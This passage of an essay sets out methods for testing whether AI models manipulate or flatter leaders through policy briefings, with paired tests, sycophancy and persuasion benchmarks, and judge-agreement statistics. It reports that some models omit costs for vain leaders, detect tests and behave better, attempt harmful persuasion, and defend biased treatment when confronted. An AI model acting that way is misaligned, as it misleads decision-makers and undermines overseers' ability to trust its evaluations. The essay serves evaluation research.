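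This list also has no category for rivalry. The nearest is "othering", which sets one group against another. But A resents one person, and the AI can exploit that resentment without criticizing that person's country, so anyone testing briefings for leaders would have to add a category for rivalry.

El-Sayed and colleagues think personalisation does little harm by itself, which fits Draft 2. They also cover text that one person uses word for word to persuade another. A minister would use Draft 3 this way, but Akbulut and colleagues left such use out of their experiments.

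*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. It gave models 600 statements to argue for, from harmless facts to incitement to violence. Another model played a sceptical listener, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. On 100 plainly harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion 59 times, though it refused every direct request to help with the same acts.

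The group's later update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Developers can evidently train models to comply less often. But the test doesn't distinguish an honest memo from a manipulative one, because both are attempts to persuade. It is more useful as a reason to test a model in every role, since GPT-4o was much stricter about helping with an act than about persuading someone else to do it.

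Sycophancy tests measure faults closer to those of an adviser. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes three such tests. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. A test named after its lead author, Perez, measures how often a model repeats the user's opinions back to them. ELEPHANT measures how far a model goes to protect the user's "face", the image they want to have of themselves. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) is about excessive praise, so it is probably the closest to Draft 4.

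A tester could adapt SycEval by having a simulated A insist that B's ships are harmless and checking whether the model drops its warning about them from the next version of the memo. This test works only when A is the user, because if his defence minister commissions the memo, the model may flatter A while being frank with the minister.

### A paired test

Williams and colleagues compared their model's replies to two nearly identical users with different character traits. The same method suits briefings for leaders, and it would catch a model that manipulates a few leaders but treats most of them well.

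Suppose a developer writes 400 proposals, each with one serious drawback. For each proposal, the model writes one briefing for a vain leader and another for a neutral one. Only the file describing the leader differs between the two tasks. Judges who haven't seen the files check whether each briefing states the drawback.

| | Neutral leader: cost stated | Neutral leader: cost omitted |
|---|---|---|
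| **Vain leader: cost stated** | 332 pairs | 10 pairs |
| **Vain leader: cost omitted** | 38 pairs | 20 pairs |

The model omits the cost for only the vain leader in 38 of the 400 pairs and for only the neutral leader in 10, a difference of 28 pairs, or 7 percentage points.

Models vary their wording from one attempt to the next, so some of these differences are accidental. If vanity made no difference, the 48 pairs in which only one leader missed the cost should split about evenly, with 24 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

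(38 − 10)² / (38 + 10) = 784 / 48 ≈ 16.3.

If there were no real difference, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5 percent of the time, and one as large as 16.3 would occur less than once in 10,000. The developer can therefore be confident that the file affects what the model leaves out. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 4 to 10 points.

A random sample of briefings could easily miss this. If 2 percent of leaders were vain, a sample of 400 would include about eight briefings for vain leaders. At the rates in the table, the model would omit the cost from about one of those eight and about 29 of the others, and nobody would see a pattern.

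The developer also needs a limit on the total number of omissions, because a model can do well on the paired test and still break the rule. In 20 pairs, the model left the cost out of both briefings. A model that omitted every cost for every leader would show no bias on the test.

A small bias could also go unnoticed. If the excess were 2 percentage points and the model still treated the leaders differently in 12 percent of pairs, the developer would need about 1,150 pairs before the test statistic passed 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level. A model can easily write briefings for that many pairs, but people have to check them.

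The developer would need other sets of pairs in which only the leader's resentment or reading habits differ. If the developer also trains the model on pairs, it should reserve some for the final test. Otherwise the model may learn the right answers for only those proposals, and the developer would be as misled as anyone who trusted the improved scores that Williams and colleagues got from safety examples.

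### What may differ between the briefings

The model doesn't have to offer every leader the same terms. If a vain leader would value a signing ceremony and a neutral one would prefer a shorter notice period, it should use that information. Each leader then gets an agreement that suits him, and he can read what is in it.

B's ships could gather the same information from A's tests however vain A is, so the briefing must not describe that risk differently because of his vanity. The same goes for forecasts. The model may mention credit only to the leader who cares about it, but if it tells both leaders how long the good press will last, it should give them the same answer.

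New terms can add costs. If the vain leader's version includes a ceremony, for example, his briefing has to include what the ceremony will cost. The developer should therefore run the test once with the terms fixed, in which case both briefings should list the same costs. It can then run the test again with the model free to propose terms, and have the judges compare each briefing with the agreement it describes.

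Reading habits are a special case because the rule lets them affect where the costs appear. If a president skips annexes, the model may move a cost from an annex to the first page, but a model that moved a cost from the first page to an annex would be using the file to hide it from him.

### Testing disclosure, and the judges

The paired test can catch a missing cost but not a first page that plays on resentment. To catch that, a developer could use the honest note that explains each choice in a draft. Volunteers would play the leader and decide whether to sign. They would then read the note and could change their decision or complain.

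Suppose 100 people sign after reading Draft 2 and another 100 sign after reading Draft 3. If 4 people in the first group and 35 in the second withdraw after reading the note, Draft 3 depended heavily on what its readers didn't know. Complaints from people who don't withdraw matter too, because an influence can still affect people after they learn about it.

People who have read the system's records should write the note, not the model under test. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in writing before answering, the models nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. When the researchers confronted one model about treating users differently, it tended to end the conversation or defend what it had done.

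Judges have to agree with each other for any of this to mean much. Raw agreement can mislead when violations are rare. If two judges each flag 10 percent of briefings at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of them, mostly by passing the same ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved. If they agreed on 90 percent of briefings, kappa would be

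(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kowal and colleagues used an AI judge to decide, yes or no, whether each message tried to persuade. It agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 84 percent of messages, with a kappa of 0.66. The researchers' agreement with one another was 0.57 on a similar scale for several judges. When the AI judge rated the strength of persuasion on a 100-point scale, it was hardly ever right and repeatedly gave the same few numbers, such as 85.

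Manipulation is harder to judge. Akbulut and colleagues' AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it matched ordinary people's labels on only 57 percent of difficult ones. Experts agreed slightly more with the AI than with the ordinary people, but agreed only weakly with either.

It's better to ask judges narrow questions. "Does the first page mention the risk from B's ships?" will get more consistent answers than "Is this manipulative?" The rule's ban on appeals that weaken a leader's judgment can't be reduced to narrow questions, so the developer should publish how often the judges disagreed about it, because a pass means very little when they split evenly.

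### Where testing falls short

A model may detect a test and behave better than usual. A person shown four hundred pairs of leaders who differ only in vanity would suspect a test, and a model might detect one too. A developer can hide the test among ordinary tasks, or rerun real requests with one detail of the file changed, but can't be certain that the model didn't detect the test.

Reading the model's reasoning is an unreliable check. Williams and colleagues found that training models on approval distorted their written reasoning, even though the models had not reasoned in writing during that training. They also cite earlier evidence that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Developers should still read it, since it sometimes revealed a willingness to manipulate users that was not stated in the replies. But a harmless explanation of why a memo opens with B is weak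 evidence that the model had no other reason.

Leaders are rarely available for experiments. Serving politicians have answered hypothetical questions for researchers, but a president is unlikely to let a company test appeals to his resentment on him. Former ministers and senior officials would be better substitutes than students or online volunteers, though they would still be deciding about a hypothetical treaty.

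Little published work on AI evaluation covers foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records published since 2018 and found 12 relevant papers. Seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five covered real-world matters such as military decisions, escalation risk and bias about disputed territory. Judging by their titles, none was about how an AI presents a proposal to a particular leader.

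The count is limited because the screening relied mostly on titles and abstracts, and governments may have run classified tests of their own. But Pozniak and Sania give good reasons to expect a shortage of tests. Governments don't release records of sensitive negotiations, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a leader had refused to sign. Officials also disagree about what counts as success.

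They recommend testing models on small tasks with checkable results and leaving larger judgments to people who can answer for them. The paired test fits this advice because a reviewer can check whether a briefing mentions B's ships without knowing whether the missile agreement will prevent a war. They also want the tests repeated, because companies keep updating their models and A's office can learn little about the version it uses now from a test of last year's.

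Publishing the tests also carries a risk. Pozniak and Sania warn that better evaluation can also improve systems built for manipulation. A ranked list of the appeals that work best on vain presidents would help someone who wanted to send Draft 3. A developer could publish its methods and failure rates but show the most effective memos only to outside auditors, under controlled access.
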